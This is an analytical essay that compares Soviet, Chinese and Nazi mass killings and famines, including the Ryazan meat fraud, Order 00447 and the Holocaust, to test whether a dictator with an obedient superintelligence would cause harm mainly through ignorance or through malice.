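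Mao eventually retreated from the Leap, and his reasons are evidence of how much goodwill he had. The reports from Xinyang may have moved him, so that once *h* was high enough, even a small concern for the peasants outweighed the Leap. But by the autumn of 1960 he had other reasons to retreat. Starving peasants were too weak to farm, they had eaten the seed, and the harvest had fallen short again. The countryside was also the party's base of support, and the government later ran propaganda campaigns to keep that support. When Mao ordered a million workers in Gansu province back from industry to farming that October, he explained that nobody can do without grain. A ruler whose machines grew the grain would not have needed those workers on farms, and would have had only his concern for the peasants to stop him.

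## Soviet grain seizures in 1932–33 and the Ryazan meat campaign of 1959

In 1932 the Soviet government demanded more grain than its peasants could spare, and in 1959 it asked the Ryazan region for more meat than the region could produce. Both times, officials had good reason to fear admitting that the target was impossible. The grain campaign killed millions of people, while the meat campaign left debts, slaughtered herds and one suicide. Herd uses the meat campaign as an example of what goes wrong under dictators. But incompetence and false reports occurred in both campaigns, so they can't explain on their own why only the grain campaign ended in mass death.

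### The Ryazan meat campaign

Ryazan, a region southeast of Moscow, had 1.46 million people in the late 1950s, most of them in villages. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki 2013) reconstructs the campaign from party archives. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to catch up with the United States in meat production, which meant roughly tripling output. Ryazan had delivered 48,400 tonnes of meat in 1958, and in December its party conference pledged 75,000 for the following year. The regional party chief, Aleksei Larionov, telephoned Khrushchev to tell him about the pledge. Three days later an official arrived from Moscow and, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf, asked for 150,000 tonnes. Larionov agreed, and *Pravda* put the new pledge on its front page.

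By October 1959 Ryazan did not have enough cattle left to meet the plan. Larionov set up a "meat commission", which took animals from farms and private households. Its members telephoned district party secretaries before dawn to demand more, and one official remembered calls at eleven at night demanding 600 tonnes by nine the next morning. According to one rumour, the region's leaders would hang from hooks in Larionov's ceiling if the plan failed. Hundreds of thousands of cattle were slaughtered in the campaign. Ryazan had been the country's top milk-producing region the year before, so many must have been dairy cows and breeding stock that the region needed for later years.

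On 16 December Ryazan announced that it had delivered the full 150,000 tonnes, but it had produced only 60,000. Investigators later traced almost all of the other 90,000.

| What Ryazan counted as its meat in 1959 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Meat the region produced | 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought on the market, often in other regions or in Moscow shops | 39,500 |
| Cattle weighed for the plan but left on the farms to fatten, some of them counted twice or invented | 31,200 |
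| Meat that existed only on forged receipts | 16,800 |

The forged receipts counted the same meat more than once. Shops sold meat back to the farms on paper, and the farms delivered it to the state again as new. The purchases outside the plan cost 237 million roubles, and the campaign left the region's collective farms almost 350 million roubles in debt.

Some people tried to warn Moscow. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for a district procurement office, wrote to Khrushchev describing the forged paperwork and asking where the meat was. The district's party secretary called a meeting at which one speaker after another denounced Evtiukhin as a drunkard, and collected more than 60 signatures on a statement that he was lying. Moscow believed the signatories, although it had also received a convincing warning from another district. By the summer there were too many leaks to suppress.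 Larionov, who had meanwhile pledged 200,000 tonnes for 1960, killed himself on 22 September, the day before his dismissal. Khrushchev then approved investigations in other regions, and many regional party chiefs lost their posts.

Gorlizki argues that fear alone cannot explain a fraud on this scale. The party chief in Kirov, a similar region, also bullied his subordinates during a meat drive, but they falsified much less. In Ryazan, Larionov's district secretaries had worked with him for years and trusted one another to keep quiet. This makes Ryazan a good case for premise 2, because a superintelligence that could count cattle would not have had to rely on figures signed by 60 people. Khrushchev wanted more meat, and he had nothing to gain from forged receipts or the loss of a dairy herd.

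Khrushchev is less convincing as an example of an unchecked ruler, because his colleagues deposed him in 1964 and cited Ryazan as evidence of his recklessness.

### How the grain campaign worked

From late 1929 Joseph Stalin's government forced peasants to give up their own farms and join collective ones, a policy called collectivisation. The state took part of each harvest, for the same uses as in China later. Peasants slaughtered or neglected the animals they were about to lose, and the country lost about 40% of its horses and cattle in three years. The government also exiled about two million people as *kulaks*, a label for supposedly rich peasants that was often given to the better farmers. After a poor harvest in 1931 the state did not lower its demands. Hungry villagers ate their seed grain, which made the next harvest smaller.

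*The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) estimates what this did to Ukraine. Official harvest figures from these years are exaggerated, so the paper calculates the harvest from the grain the state had physically counted and the share of the harvest it had taken, which was recorded in a classified report.

| Ukraine, millions of tonnes of grain | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 |
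|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 23.2 | 16.8 | 9.1 |
| Taken by the state | 7.7 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Share taken | 33% | 43% | 46% |

After the 1932 harvest, rural Ukrainians had about 0.5 kilograms of grain each per day. By Soviet guidelines they needed 0.78 to live and work, and in the famine of 1921–22 people had starved in regions with less than 0.63. If the state had taken grain from Ukraine's villages only to feed Ukraine's towns, everyone in the republic would have had 0.79. Without any Ukrainian grain, the other republics would have had about 1 kilogram per person if they had shared their own equally.

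Historians disagree about why the harvest fell. Davies and Wheatcroft (2006), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33*, blame both bad weather and earlier Soviet policies. *Stalin's Famine*, a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, cites Naumenko's finding that the weather does not predict the fall in Ukraine, which leaves collectivisation as the likely cause. Either way, the state's own mistakes were a large part of the cause, so the fall in the harvest is evidence of incompetence.

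The state then used force to collect what remained. In August 1932 Stalin pushed through a decree that made theft of collective-farm property, including grain, punishable by death. Officials blacklisted villages that missed their quotas. They seized other food there as well as grain, stopped deliveries of food and manufactured goods, and deported some of the inhabitants. On 22 January 1933 Moscow barred peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus, a grain region in southern Russia with a largely Ukrainian population. *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited* (Ellman, 2007) reports that by 20 March the police had caught 225,000 people and sent 87% of them home. The country exported 1.8 million tonnes of grain from the 1932 harvest, enough by Ellman's estimate to feed more than five million people for a year.

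### The death toll

Estimates of deaths across the Soviet Union range from 5 to 10.8 million, and historians most often cite seven million. Between 2.6 and 3.9 million people died in Ukraine and between 1 and 1.5 million in Kazakhstan. Markevich and colleagues subtract these from seven million to get 1.6 to 3.4 million for Russia, assuming that nobody died of famine in the other republics. Ukraine lost roughly 82 to 122 people per thousand and Russia 15 to 32.

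Kazakhstan suffered even more in proportion to its population, for somewhat different reasons. Many Kazakhs lived by herding, and the state collectivized their livestock without arranging proper care for the animals. Ellman regards this as closer to negligence than to a plan to kill. Of the three republics, Kazakhstan best fits Herd's account.

### Whether Stalin meant peasants to starve

Nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve anyone. The British-American historian Robert Conquest was for years the best-known advocate of the view that Stalin caused the famine on purpose. *Ukrainian Famine* (2021), an older article of his that reappeared online, describes a man-made famine that killed six to seven million people, and its introduction blames Stalin's hatred of Ukraine. But in 2003 Conquest wrote to Davies and Wheatcroft that he did not think Stalin had inflicted the famine on purpose.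 He thought Stalin could have prevented it once it was imminent but put other Soviet interests first, and so was "consciously abetting it".

Davies and Wheatcroft argue that the government blundered into a real shortage. It planned to export 6.2 million tonnes of grain from the 1932 harvest but exported less than a third of that. It tried to build up reserves in case of war with Japan, but by July 1933 it held less than two months' supply. It cut bread rations in the towns so far that urban death rates in Russia doubled that summer, and it would hardly have done this to its own workers if it had plenty of grain. Between February and July 1933 the Politburo, the party's top committee, issued 35 secret decisions to send food to the countryside. The secret police criticised local officials in their reports for taking peasants' last stocks, as though this broke the party's rules. Davies and Wheatcroft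 question how anyone could have carried out a policy of starvation under Stalin when neither the police nor the party leaders knew about it.

They still hold him more responsible for the famine than anyone else, and say he cared more about industrialisation than about peasants' lives.

Michael Ellman, an economist who studies the Soviet Union, accepts most of these facts but thinks some of the deaths may have been deliberate. In *The Role of Leadership Perceptions and of Intent in the Soviet Famine*, he attributes some deaths to events outside anyone's control, such as the drought of 1931, and others to the unintended results of policies with other aims. He suspects that a third group, which he says may have been very small, died because of a policy of starving people whom Stalin regarded as enemies.

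Ellman's evidence is mostly about how Stalin saw the peasants. In May 1933 he wrote to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that grain growers had been waging a "quiet" war against Soviet power and would have left the workers and the army without bread. In a speech that February, Stalin had quoted Lenin's line that "he who does not work, neither shall he eat" and applied it to peasants who idled. Local officials repeated the slogan as a reason to let people die. Ellman also notes that the leadership planned to deport two million people in early 1933, then dropped most of the plan as the famine deaths rose. He suggests that starvation was a cheaper way to get rid of the same people than deportation.

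The speech and the letter are good evidence that Stalin thought many of the starving deserved it. The deportation argument is weaker, because the government had enough reason to cut back the plan even if it gave no thought to the famine. The police had put the cost at 1.4 billion roubles, and the party chief in Western Siberia had objected to the numbers.

Much of the disagreement is about what "intent" means. Davies and Wheatcroft look for a decision whose purpose was to kill peasants. Ellman prefers a test from English murder cases, under which a jury may infer intent if death was a natural consequence of what the defendant did and the defendant foresaw it. Stalin sent starving people back to starving villages and exported grain during a famine. His only defence under this test would be that he did not foresee the result, which Ellman finds hard to believe of a man who ruled a peasant country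 with a long history of famines. Ellman therefore considers a verdict of mass murder, not just manslaughter, reasonable. Genocide in the strict legal sense requires a specific intent to destroy a group, and on that charge he would vote "not guilty" or "not proven". Stalin would be guilty of genocide under a looser standard, which requires only that he should have known the result, but Ellman notes that the Atlantic slave trade and a good deal of colonial history would then count as genocide too.

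Neither the murder test nor Marcus's two degrees of famine crime separates indifference from ideology, and Herd's argument depends on that distinction. Free machinery could have saved peasants whose deaths Stalin merely accepted, but not those he wanted dead as class enemies.

### Why Ukrainians died at higher rates

The Ukrainian historian Stanislav Kulʹchytsʹkyi (2015) distinguishes the famine across the Soviet Union, which he describes as an unwanted result of Stalin's economic policies, from what he calls the *holodomors*, or killings by hunger, in particular parts of the country. Stalin was certainly worried about Ukraine. About fifty of its district party committees had spoken out against the grain quotas, and in August 1932 he wrote that the government might lose the republic. In December the Politburo accused Ukrainian nationalists in the party of sabotaging the collections.

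Markevich and colleagues tested whether this suspicion led to deaths. Because Soviet records do not give deaths by ethnicity, the researchers compared 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. They checked whether deaths in 1933 rose more where ethnic Ukrainians had made up a larger share of the population in the 1926 census, after allowing for how urban each province was and how much grain its weather and soil should have produced. They estimated that an entirely Ukrainian province would have had 51 more famine deaths per thousand people than one with no Ukrainians. Among provinces with the same share of Ukrainians, those that grew less grain did not have more deaths.

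Other features of Ukrainian areas, such as their farming or customs, could have produced this pattern, so the study includes several checks. The pattern also appears among districts within the same province and among Ukrainians living outside Ukraine. It doesn't appear for other ethnic minorities or in the Russian famine of 1892. Death rates were sharply lower just across the border in Russia, but the difference disappears after adjusting for each district's share of Ukrainians.

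Markevich and colleagues calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, the three republics would have had 77% fewer famine deaths and Ukraine 92% fewer. Unequal grain collection accounts for about half of this effect. Other things equal, the state took a share of the 1932 harvest that was 18 percentage points higher from a fully Ukrainian province than from one with no Ukrainians. The output targets planners published in 1928, before the famine, were already higher for Ukrainian areas than for others with the same recorded harvest.

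These percentages assume fewer Ukrainian deaths and no additional deaths elsewhere, so they describe a state that took less grain overall, not one that took the same amount more fairly. They also leave out Kazakhstan, which has no reliable records of deaths for these years. And a policy biased against Ukrainians was not necessarily intended to kill them. The study's tentative explanation is that the government repressed Ukrainians to control agriculture, because they were the largest group on the best grain land and resisted collectivisation especially strongly. If so, the motive was mostly insecurity, which a superintelligence is supposed to remove.

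### Why only one of the plans killed millions

The grain seizures caused a famine and the meat campaign did not, partly because people can live without meat, while grain supplied about two-thirds of a Soviet peasant's calories in the 1930s. The country also had food to spare in 1959, so Ryazan's agents could buy what they lacked from other regions. In 1932 the shortage reached the towns as well, and a blacklisted village could not buy food even if someone had it to sell.

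Fraud also protected people in Ryazan. About a third of the meat the region claimed either consisted of animals still on farms or did not exist, so nobody had to seize it. Grain was harder to fake because the state counted it on arrival. Anyone trying to meet a grain quota had to take food from people, and peasants who held some back risked a labour camp or execution.

The biggest difference was whom the leaders blamed. Khrushchev's government blamed and sacked its own officials when the meat plan collapsed, whereas Stalin's government blamed the peasants for the grain shortfall and punished whole villages by taking the rest of their food. Missed deliveries were the best available sign that a village had nothing left, but Stalin took them as a sign that it was hiding grain, so the hungriest villages could be punished most harshly.

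Too much differed between 1932 and 1959 for two cases to show how much each difference mattered. They do show that gross incompetence does not always kill many people, although it can, as in Mao's war on sparrows. The famine would not have happened without incompetence. Ellman thinks two good harvests would have prevented it, except perhaps among the Kazakh herders. But it also required a government willing to take food by force from people who had too little and then stop them from leaving.

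### Whether better information would have saved them

Stalin was misinformed about the harvest in the summer of 1932. He maintained that it was bigger than the last one, when in Ukraine it was little more than half the size. A true count could have helped by showing him that the missing grain did not exist. But he would also have had to change his mind about the peasants, and when fifty district committees objected to the quotas, he only doubted their loyalty. He might have trusted an AI that had no Ukrainian neighbours and no career to protect. This is the best case for premise 2 in the famine.

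Unlike Mao's planners, who kept their quotas fixed, Stalin responded to bad news. Between August 1932 and January 1933 he approved three cuts to the grain quota for Ukraine's peasants, lowering it from 5.83 million tonnes to 3.77 million. But the state still collected 3.53 million tonnes, nearly all of the final quota. Ellman thinks the cuts only recognised that there was no more grain to take. If so, making them earlier would have spared villages some of the searches and arrests but left them little more to eat, and to save lives Stalin would have had to demand less grain than he could take by force.

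By early 1933 the government knew that people were starving. It was sending secret relief, and in March the Ukrainian party leader, Stanislav Kosior, asked Moscow for more food. Markevich and colleagues put the aid to Ukraine at 176,200 tonnes, or about 15 grams per person per day. Raising the food supply of the roughly 25 million people in Ukraine's villages to the level at which regions had escaped famine in 1921–22 would have taken about 1.2 million tonnes over a year. That is less than the country exported from the same harvest, although by spring the government could not recover grain it had already shipped. Officials in Moscow were intelligent enough to see that people without food would die if the police sent them home. Ellman roughly estimates that closing the borders killed 150,000 people.

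Foreign help would have been the nearest thing to the free offers that Herd imagines. During the famine of 1921–22, Lenin let in American relief workers, who saved many lives. In February 1932 Hryhorii Petrovsky, the president of Soviet Ukraine, proposed asking for help again. Ellman estimates that half a million tonnes of grain from abroad, partly donated and partly bought at the low prices of the time, could have prevented 1.5 million deaths. Stalin never asked for it, according to Davies and Wheatcroft because the country was short of foreign currency and because an appeal would have exposed his claims about the success of collectivisation. His refusal shows that he would let a very large number of people die to avoid embarrassment, but it doesn't prove that he would have turned down grain from a superintelligence, which could have delivered it free and in secret.

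## Killing by order: Stalin's Great Terror and the Holocaust

In 1937 Stalin's secret police, the NKVD, sent each region a quota of people to shoot. Historians agree that he intended these deaths, though they still argue about whether he meant peasants to starve in 1933. In 1941 Nazi Germany set out to kill every Jew it could reach. Death was the purpose of both policies, so a more capable or better informed government might have killed more people. These two cases are therefore harder to reconcile with premise 1 than any famine is.

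### Order 00447

On 3 July 1937 Stalin sent a telegram giving regional party secretaries five days to report how many kulaks and criminals who had returned from exile they would shoot and how many they would deport. Stalin met Nikolai Ezhov, head of the NKVD, fifteen times that month, and on 30 July Ezhov issued Order 00447. It sorted "former kulaks, criminals, and other anti-Soviet elements" into people to shoot and people to imprison, and set limits for both in 65 regions. Panels of three officials, called troikas, approved the sentences in secret without trying the cases.

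The order invited regional police chiefs to ask for higher limits, and they sent in many requests. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2006) gives the totals from the police archives.

| | Executions | Prison sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the original order | 75,950 | 193,000 |
| Increases approved by the Politburo | 150,500 | 33,250 |
| Increases approved by the NKVD alone | 129,655 | 170,960 |
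| Total approved | 356,105 | 397,210 |
| Sentences carried out | 386,798 | 380,599 |

The police shot five times as many people as the order had first allowed. In Western Siberia, the police chief said in early July that he could have 10,924 people shot, and received a limit of 5,000. His officers then sentenced almost 14,000 people to death, and were ecstatic to come second among the regions.

Officers had reasons to exceed their targets. An officer who released somebody later exposed as an enemy could be arrested himself, and Ezhov replaced Ukraine's police chief with a more fanatical man even though the first had arrested 160,000 people. Torture produced false confessions, and people were shot because of them. It also produced new suspects, because a confession had to name accomplices. If each prisoner named five others, one arrest would lead to 5, then 25, then 125.

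Stalin was well informed about all this. He skipped his usual long holiday to supervise the campaign and signed many death lists himself. Relatives sent the state prosecutor 50,000 to 60,000 letters a month protesting that the prisoners were innocent. Stalin may not have seen every increase that the NKVD approved on its own, but when he wanted to end the operation, in November 1938, he did so with one decree. By then Soviet authorities had convicted 1.4 million people and shot 687,000 of them, including the victims of separate campaigns against national minorities.

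### Why a ruler might kill people he knows are loyal

Stalin told party members that a denunciation was useful even if it was right only 5% of the time. Ezhov told his officers that it was "better that ten innocent people should suffer than one spy get away".

A hypothetical example shows how such ratios arise. Suppose that 10,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 are enemies of the ruler, and that the police have a test that catches 90% of enemies but wrongly flags 10% of loyal people. The police would condemn 9,000 enemies and 99,000 innocents, because loyal people far outnumber enemies. One in twelve of the condemned would be an enemy, which is still better than the rate Stalin said he would accept. Even if the test wrongly flagged only 1% of loyal people, the police would condemn 9,900 innocents, slightly more than the 9,000 enemies.

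Gregory and colleagues ask when a ruler would go ahead anyway. In their model, the ruler falls if enemies make up more than a certain share of the population. He can't see who they are, so he removes people whom the police have labelled as enemies until the share drops to the safe level. Let *α* be the share of enemies at the start, *θ* the largest share he can survive, and *π* the proportion of labelled people who really are enemies. The share of the population he must remove is

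*m* = (*α* − *θ*) / (*π* − *θ*)

This holds when *α* is above *θ* and *π* is too. In the example, *α* is 1%. If the ruler thinks he can survive 0.5%, the formula gives these numbers:

| | 10% of loyal people wrongly flagged | 1% wrongly flagged | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People removed | 63,830 | 10,611 | 5,025 |
| Enemies among them | 5,319 | 5,053 | 5,025 |
| Loyal people among them | 58,511 | 5,558 | 0 |

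The ruler with the crude test knows that more than nine in ten of his victims are loyal. He removes them because he can't reach his enemies otherwise, so he isn't making a mistake. *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011), the published version of the study, concludes that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill people who are not his enemies.

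This partly supports Herd. The 58,511 innocent victims died because of a kind of ignorance, and a superintelligence that could read loyalty perfectly would have spared them all. If it also made revolt impossible, *θ* would rise above *α* and the ruler would have no reason to remove anyone.

Stalin's record does not fit the second half of that prediction very well. By the paper's account, he was much safer in 1937 than in 1930. His rivals were dead or awaiting execution, the Politburo had stopped holding formal meetings, and no record survives of a serious plot against him. Yet the police executed about 18,000 people in the first months of the 1930 campaign against kulaks, and more than twenty times as many under Order 00447. In 1930 Moscow had refused requests for higher limits and complained that officials were punishing the wrong peasants.

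Gregory and colleagues say the difference arose because Stalin saw more enemies in 1937 and found them harder to identify. They may be right, but they infer how many enemies he saw partly from the size of the quotas, which their model is supposed to explain. They claim only that the three campaigns they studied are consistent with the model. They also concede that few of the victims could have threatened Stalin even in the future, and they take his perception of danger as given.

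Where that perception came from matters a great deal for Herd's argument. If Stalin was afraid of a real danger, such as an invasion helped by traitors at home, then a machine that guaranteed his safety would have removed the motive. He did talk about war, and said that it takes a thousand people to build a bridge and one to destroy it. But the terror didn't closely follow the danger of war. He stopped the mass operations weeks after the Munich agreement of 1938, when war in Europe was nearer than before. He had also weakened his defences. The police arrested over half of the country's high-ranking officers, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2025). If a ruler's fear grows as his rivals disappear, he might go on finding enemies however safe he is.

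Some writers would put cruelty first. The historian Baberowski opens *Scorched Earth* (2012) with the novelist Martin Amis's line that "Stalin did it because Stalin liked it". Stalin had the wives of his closest associates arrested. This looks like cruelty, but Gregory and colleagues read it as a test of loyalty, since a man who keeps serving you after you have jailed his wife is unlikely to betray you over anything else. Stalin could have had both motives, and historians can't separate them using the archives.

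### What better detection would do

Better detection reduces the number of innocent people in each purge, but it can also make a ruler more willing to start one. In the model, the ruler weighs what he would lose through repression against what he would lose by holding elections and moving his policies towards what the public wants. Accurate police reduce his losses from repression, so he chooses it when he might otherwise have compromised.

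The model also holds the definition of an enemy fixed, but easier detection could lead a ruler to widen it. Suppose the police can now read private messages, and the ruler decides that anyone who complains about him is an enemy. If 200,000 people in the million complain, a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else condemns 180,000 complainers and 8,000 others. That is 188,000 people, compared with 108,000 under the crude test, and by the ruler's new standard only the 8,000 are mistakes.

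Something similar happened in the "national operations" that the NKVD ran alongside Order 00447, against Poles, Germans, Latvians and other minorities whom Stalin suspected of helping foreign powers. Internal passports recorded each person's nationality, so the police could find the targets easily, and Moscow set no limits on numbers. An officer told one prisoner that the NKVD had nothing against him, but that he had to sign the confession "because you are a Pole by nationality". The operations led to 247,175 executions and 96,556 prison terms, so 72% of the sentences were executions, compared with 50% under Order 00447.

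Gregory and colleagues treat these operations as a case of nearly perfect information, but their own footnotes show that police in the Perm region arrested 4,142 people in the German operation, of whom only 390 were German. Still, correct identification would not have saved the real Germans and Poles, because their nationality was the accusation against them. An AI that knew what each of them thought could have cleared them, but only if Stalin had cared more about their thoughts than their ancestry.

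### The Holocaust

Germany and its collaborators killed about six million Jews between 1941 and 1945. Mobile units shot whole communities in the occupied Soviet Union, and from late 1941 the SS, the Nazi party's armed and police organisation, also built camps to kill people with gas. In January 1942 fifteen senior officials met at Wannsee, in Berlin, to coordinate their departments. The minutes list about 11 million Jews country by country, including those of Britain and Sweden, which Germany did not control. Millions of the people on that list survived because Germany failed to conquer the places where they lived, so in this case the regime's incompetence saved lives.

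Good administration increased the death toll in the Netherlands. Dutch officials kept unusually complete population registers and issued identity cards that were hard to forge. About three-quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews died, compared with about a quarter of Jews in France. The countries also differed in other ways, including how the Germans governed them and how easily people could hide or flee. But the Dutch resistance thought the registers mattered enough to attack the Amsterdam registry office with explosives in March 1943.

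Greed was widespread in the Holocaust. The German state fined its Jews a billion Reichsmarks after the pogrom of November 1938, and from 1941 it confiscated the property of those it deported. Neighbours took flats and furniture, and officials stole for themselves. Without these rewards, fewer people might have taken part. But greed does not explain why the state killed its victims, since it could take everything they owned and leave them alive, as it had been doing for years. Many of the Jews of eastern Europe also owned very little. The SS officer in charge of the killing in occupied Poland reported loot worth about 179 million Reichsmarks from an operation that killed around 1.7 million people, or about 105 Reichsmarks per person. A German worker earned that in a little over two weeks.

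The killing also deprived Germany of labour it badly needed. In late 1941 Hinrich Lohse, the German governor of the Baltic region, asked his ministry in Berlin whether he should kill all Jews there even though the army wanted skilled workers for its arms workshops. The ministry replied that economic considerations should play no part. In November 1943 the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jewish forced labourers near Lublin in two days, many of whom had been making goods for the war. They acted partly out of fear, because prisoners had recently revolted in Warsaw, Treblinka and Sobibor. That fear does not explain the deportation of about 440,000 Jews from Hungary in the early summer of 1944, when Germany was losing on every front. The SS selected a minority for work and killed most of the rest on arrival at Auschwitz.

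The Holocaust's harm to the German war effort is easy to exaggerate. The trains from Hungary were a tiny fraction of German rail traffic, and the government sometimes put production ahead of killing. The Łódź ghetto, whose workshops sewed uniforms, lasted until August 1944, longer than any other large ghetto in occupied Poland. But this exception counts against Herd's argument, because the Nazis let the people of Łódź live for a while for their work, which a ruler with a superintelligence would never need from anyone.

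In the inequality, *g* and *s* were small or negative for much of the killing, and the doctrine, *d*, drove it. Making Hitler richer and safer would have removed some of the helpers' motives without changing his own.

### Whether facts would cure racial hatred

Herd could answer that Nazi doctrine was itself a form of ignorance. Hitler falsely believed that Jews formed a single hostile race, had betrayed Germany in 1918, and directed both Soviet communism and Western finance. If he killed Jews because he thought they would otherwise destroy Germany, then his motive depended on false beliefs, and a superintelligence that refuted them might have removed it.

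Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, makes the general case for this view in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026). He discusses a dictator's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what the dictator would want after learning any fact he wanted to know, becoming wiser and losing all fear for his position. Habryka argues that true beliefs are so useful that hardly anyone with an intact mind would choose to keep false ones that matter. He adds that most people caught up in fanatical movements turn out to be fairly normal once those around them stop encouraging the fanaticism. Germany after 1945 is a reasonable example, since most former Nazis went back to ordinary lives.

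Hitler, though, had personally encountered evidence against his doctrine. Some 100,000 Jews served in the German forces in the First World War, and about 12,000 died. Hugo Gutmann, the officer who recommended Hitler for his most prized medal, was Jewish. So was Eduard Bloch, the doctor who treated Hitler's dying mother. Hitler was grateful enough to have the police protect Bloch until he emigrated in 1940, but he treated Bloch as an exception and kept his doctrine. An AI would have far better evidence than two acquaintances, but it would be presenting it to someone practised at dismissing such evidence.

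More troublingly, hatred may outlive the belief that first justified it. One commenter on Habryka's essay describes a zealot who wants sinners in hell because he thinks God wants them there. After years of picturing a just world that way, he may still want it when he no longer believes in God. Another commenter describes someone who hates so strongly that he steers his own reflection away from any point where he might forgive. Habryka replies that this sounds like a dysfunctional loop that few people would endorse on reflection, especially with abundant resources. He also thinks a ruler who did want to torment his enemies would probably torment only the particular people he hated.

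A survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and his co-authors, offers a little evidence on whether the wish to punish depends on the belief. They asked 1,084 people in six countries whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. They counted only people who agreed, also chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Between 11% and 14% of people in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

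When asked to set the factual belief aside, a sizeable minority still want the punishment. But ticking a box about hell is easy, and these people have not spent years thinking it over with a wise adviser, or watched anyone suffer. The result is a reason to doubt that *w* is above zero for everyone a ruler might have power over. It doesn't show how many people would act on their answers.

On balance, it seems wrong to treat racial doctrine as a form of ignorance. Facts would probably have changed the minds of many followers, whose belief was shallow or convenient, but nobody can know whether they would have changed Hitler's. In his last testament, dictated the day before he killed himself, he told Germans to keep opposing the Jews without mercy, though he had no wealth or power left to gain. But he still believed the conspiracy theory about Jews, so the testament doesn't show what he would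 have wanted without it.

### Fanatics and ordinary dictators

Althaus and colleagues argue that ideological fanaticism should count as a cause in its own right. They define it as the combination of complete certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. They examined 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, excluding accidental famines. They judge fanaticism a major driver of eight of the ten worst episodes, which together account for 68% of the deaths. The exceptions are Leopold's Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War. Across all 116 episodes, they attribute 174 million deaths, or 69%, to fanatical actors.

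The same caution applies to these figures as to the shares for the Chinese famine, because Althaus and colleagues call fanaticism only one of a handful of main causes in each case. They say they are not historians and that some of their classifications are debatable. Habryka is harsher about a separate estimate in the essay, that 500 million to a billion people alive today are fanatics. He objects that the essay defines fanatics as almost incapable of changing their minds but bases the estimate mostly on surveys about support for religious or political violence, and he thinks hardly any of those counted fit the definition. He is probably right, but the argument about rulers depends only on a few real fanatics holding powerful positions.

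Hitler, Lenin and Mao were all very good at gaining power, and Althaus and colleagues point out that all three held their doctrines long before they ruled. Hitler had set out his racial theory and his case for violence in *Mein Kampf* by 1925, eight years before he took office. These cases count against the view of Habryka, who doubts that fanatics reach positions of power because he thinks the intense competition weeds out minds damaged by fanatical devotion. Fanatical governments have often gained power by letting people think freely in the areas where they needed results, such as rocketry, though the Nazis' contempt for "Jewish physics" helped to ruin their nuclear programme.

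A better objection is that most dictators today are not like Hitler, Stalin or Mao. They want to stay in power and get rich, and many have no grand plan for remaking society. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, has had critics jailed and killed, but he shows no interest in eliminating a class or a race. Althaus and colleagues find only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), with about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. If the first ruler with an obedient superintelligence resembled the typical autocrat of today, *d* would be small and Herd's argument would be much stronger.

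This offers limited reassurance, because ten of the 116 episodes caused most of the deaths. A forecast based on the typical dictator could be right nine times in ten and still miss most of the harm. A dictator who must pay his generals and keep the economy running also can't act on every prejudice, so his present behaviour may not reveal his doctrines. Without those constraints, a mild wish to be rid of some group might be enough for him to have its members killed, if he placed almost no value on their lives.

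### Famine deaths and deliberate killings

Herd's claim that mismanaged famine killed at least ten times as many people as malice depends heavily on which deaths are counted under each cause. The table below starts with Banister's estimate of 30 million deaths for the Chinese famine and the usual estimate of seven million for the Soviet one, then changes which deaths are included under each cause, one step at a time. It leaves out many other famines and massacres, so it can show how the ratio changes but not its true value.

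| What counts as deliberate killing | Deliberate (millions) | Mismanaged famine (millions) | Famine deaths per deliberate killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Terror only | 0.7 | 37 | 54 |
| Add the Holocaust | 6.7 | 37 | 5.5 |
| Add Soviet prisoners of war who died in German hands | 10 | 37 | 3.7 |
| Move the Soviet famine across | 17 | 30 | 1.8 |
| Move half of the Chinese famine across | 32 | 15 | 0.5 |

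Herd's ten-to-one claim is easily true of the two communist famines and the Great Terror, but it fails once the Holocaust is included. The ratio in the second row is only 8.3 even with the highest estimates for both famines, and 3.2 with the lowest. Althaus and colleagues attribute about 229 million deaths from mass violence to totalitarian and authoritarian governments, so mismanaged famine would have had to kill some 2.3 billion people for the claim to hold. Their total includes wars, however, and Herd might not call every death in a dictator's war malicious.

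The third row shows that starvation can be deliberate. About 3.3 million Soviet prisoners of war died in German hands, mostly from starvation, disease and exposure. Before the invasion, German planners had decided to feed their army from Soviet farmland and let millions of people there starve, so the prisoners' deaths should not be classed as famine.

The last two rows depend on a judgement about foresight. Ellman's test, taken from English murder cases, would reclassify most of the Soviet deaths as deliberate, and many of the Chinese deaths after Mao restarted the Leap were foreseeable too. Half is an arbitrary share, but at some point between none and all of them, deliberate choice overtakes mismanagement as the larger cause of death.

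Reclassifying those deaths weakens Herd's premise more than his forecast. Most of them would count as deaths from indifference, which free machinery might have prevented, whereas no offer of free goods would have met Hitler's aim. The forecast depends on how much harm would remain if someone else paid the cost of kindness, and the ratio of famine deaths to deaths from malice does not measure that.

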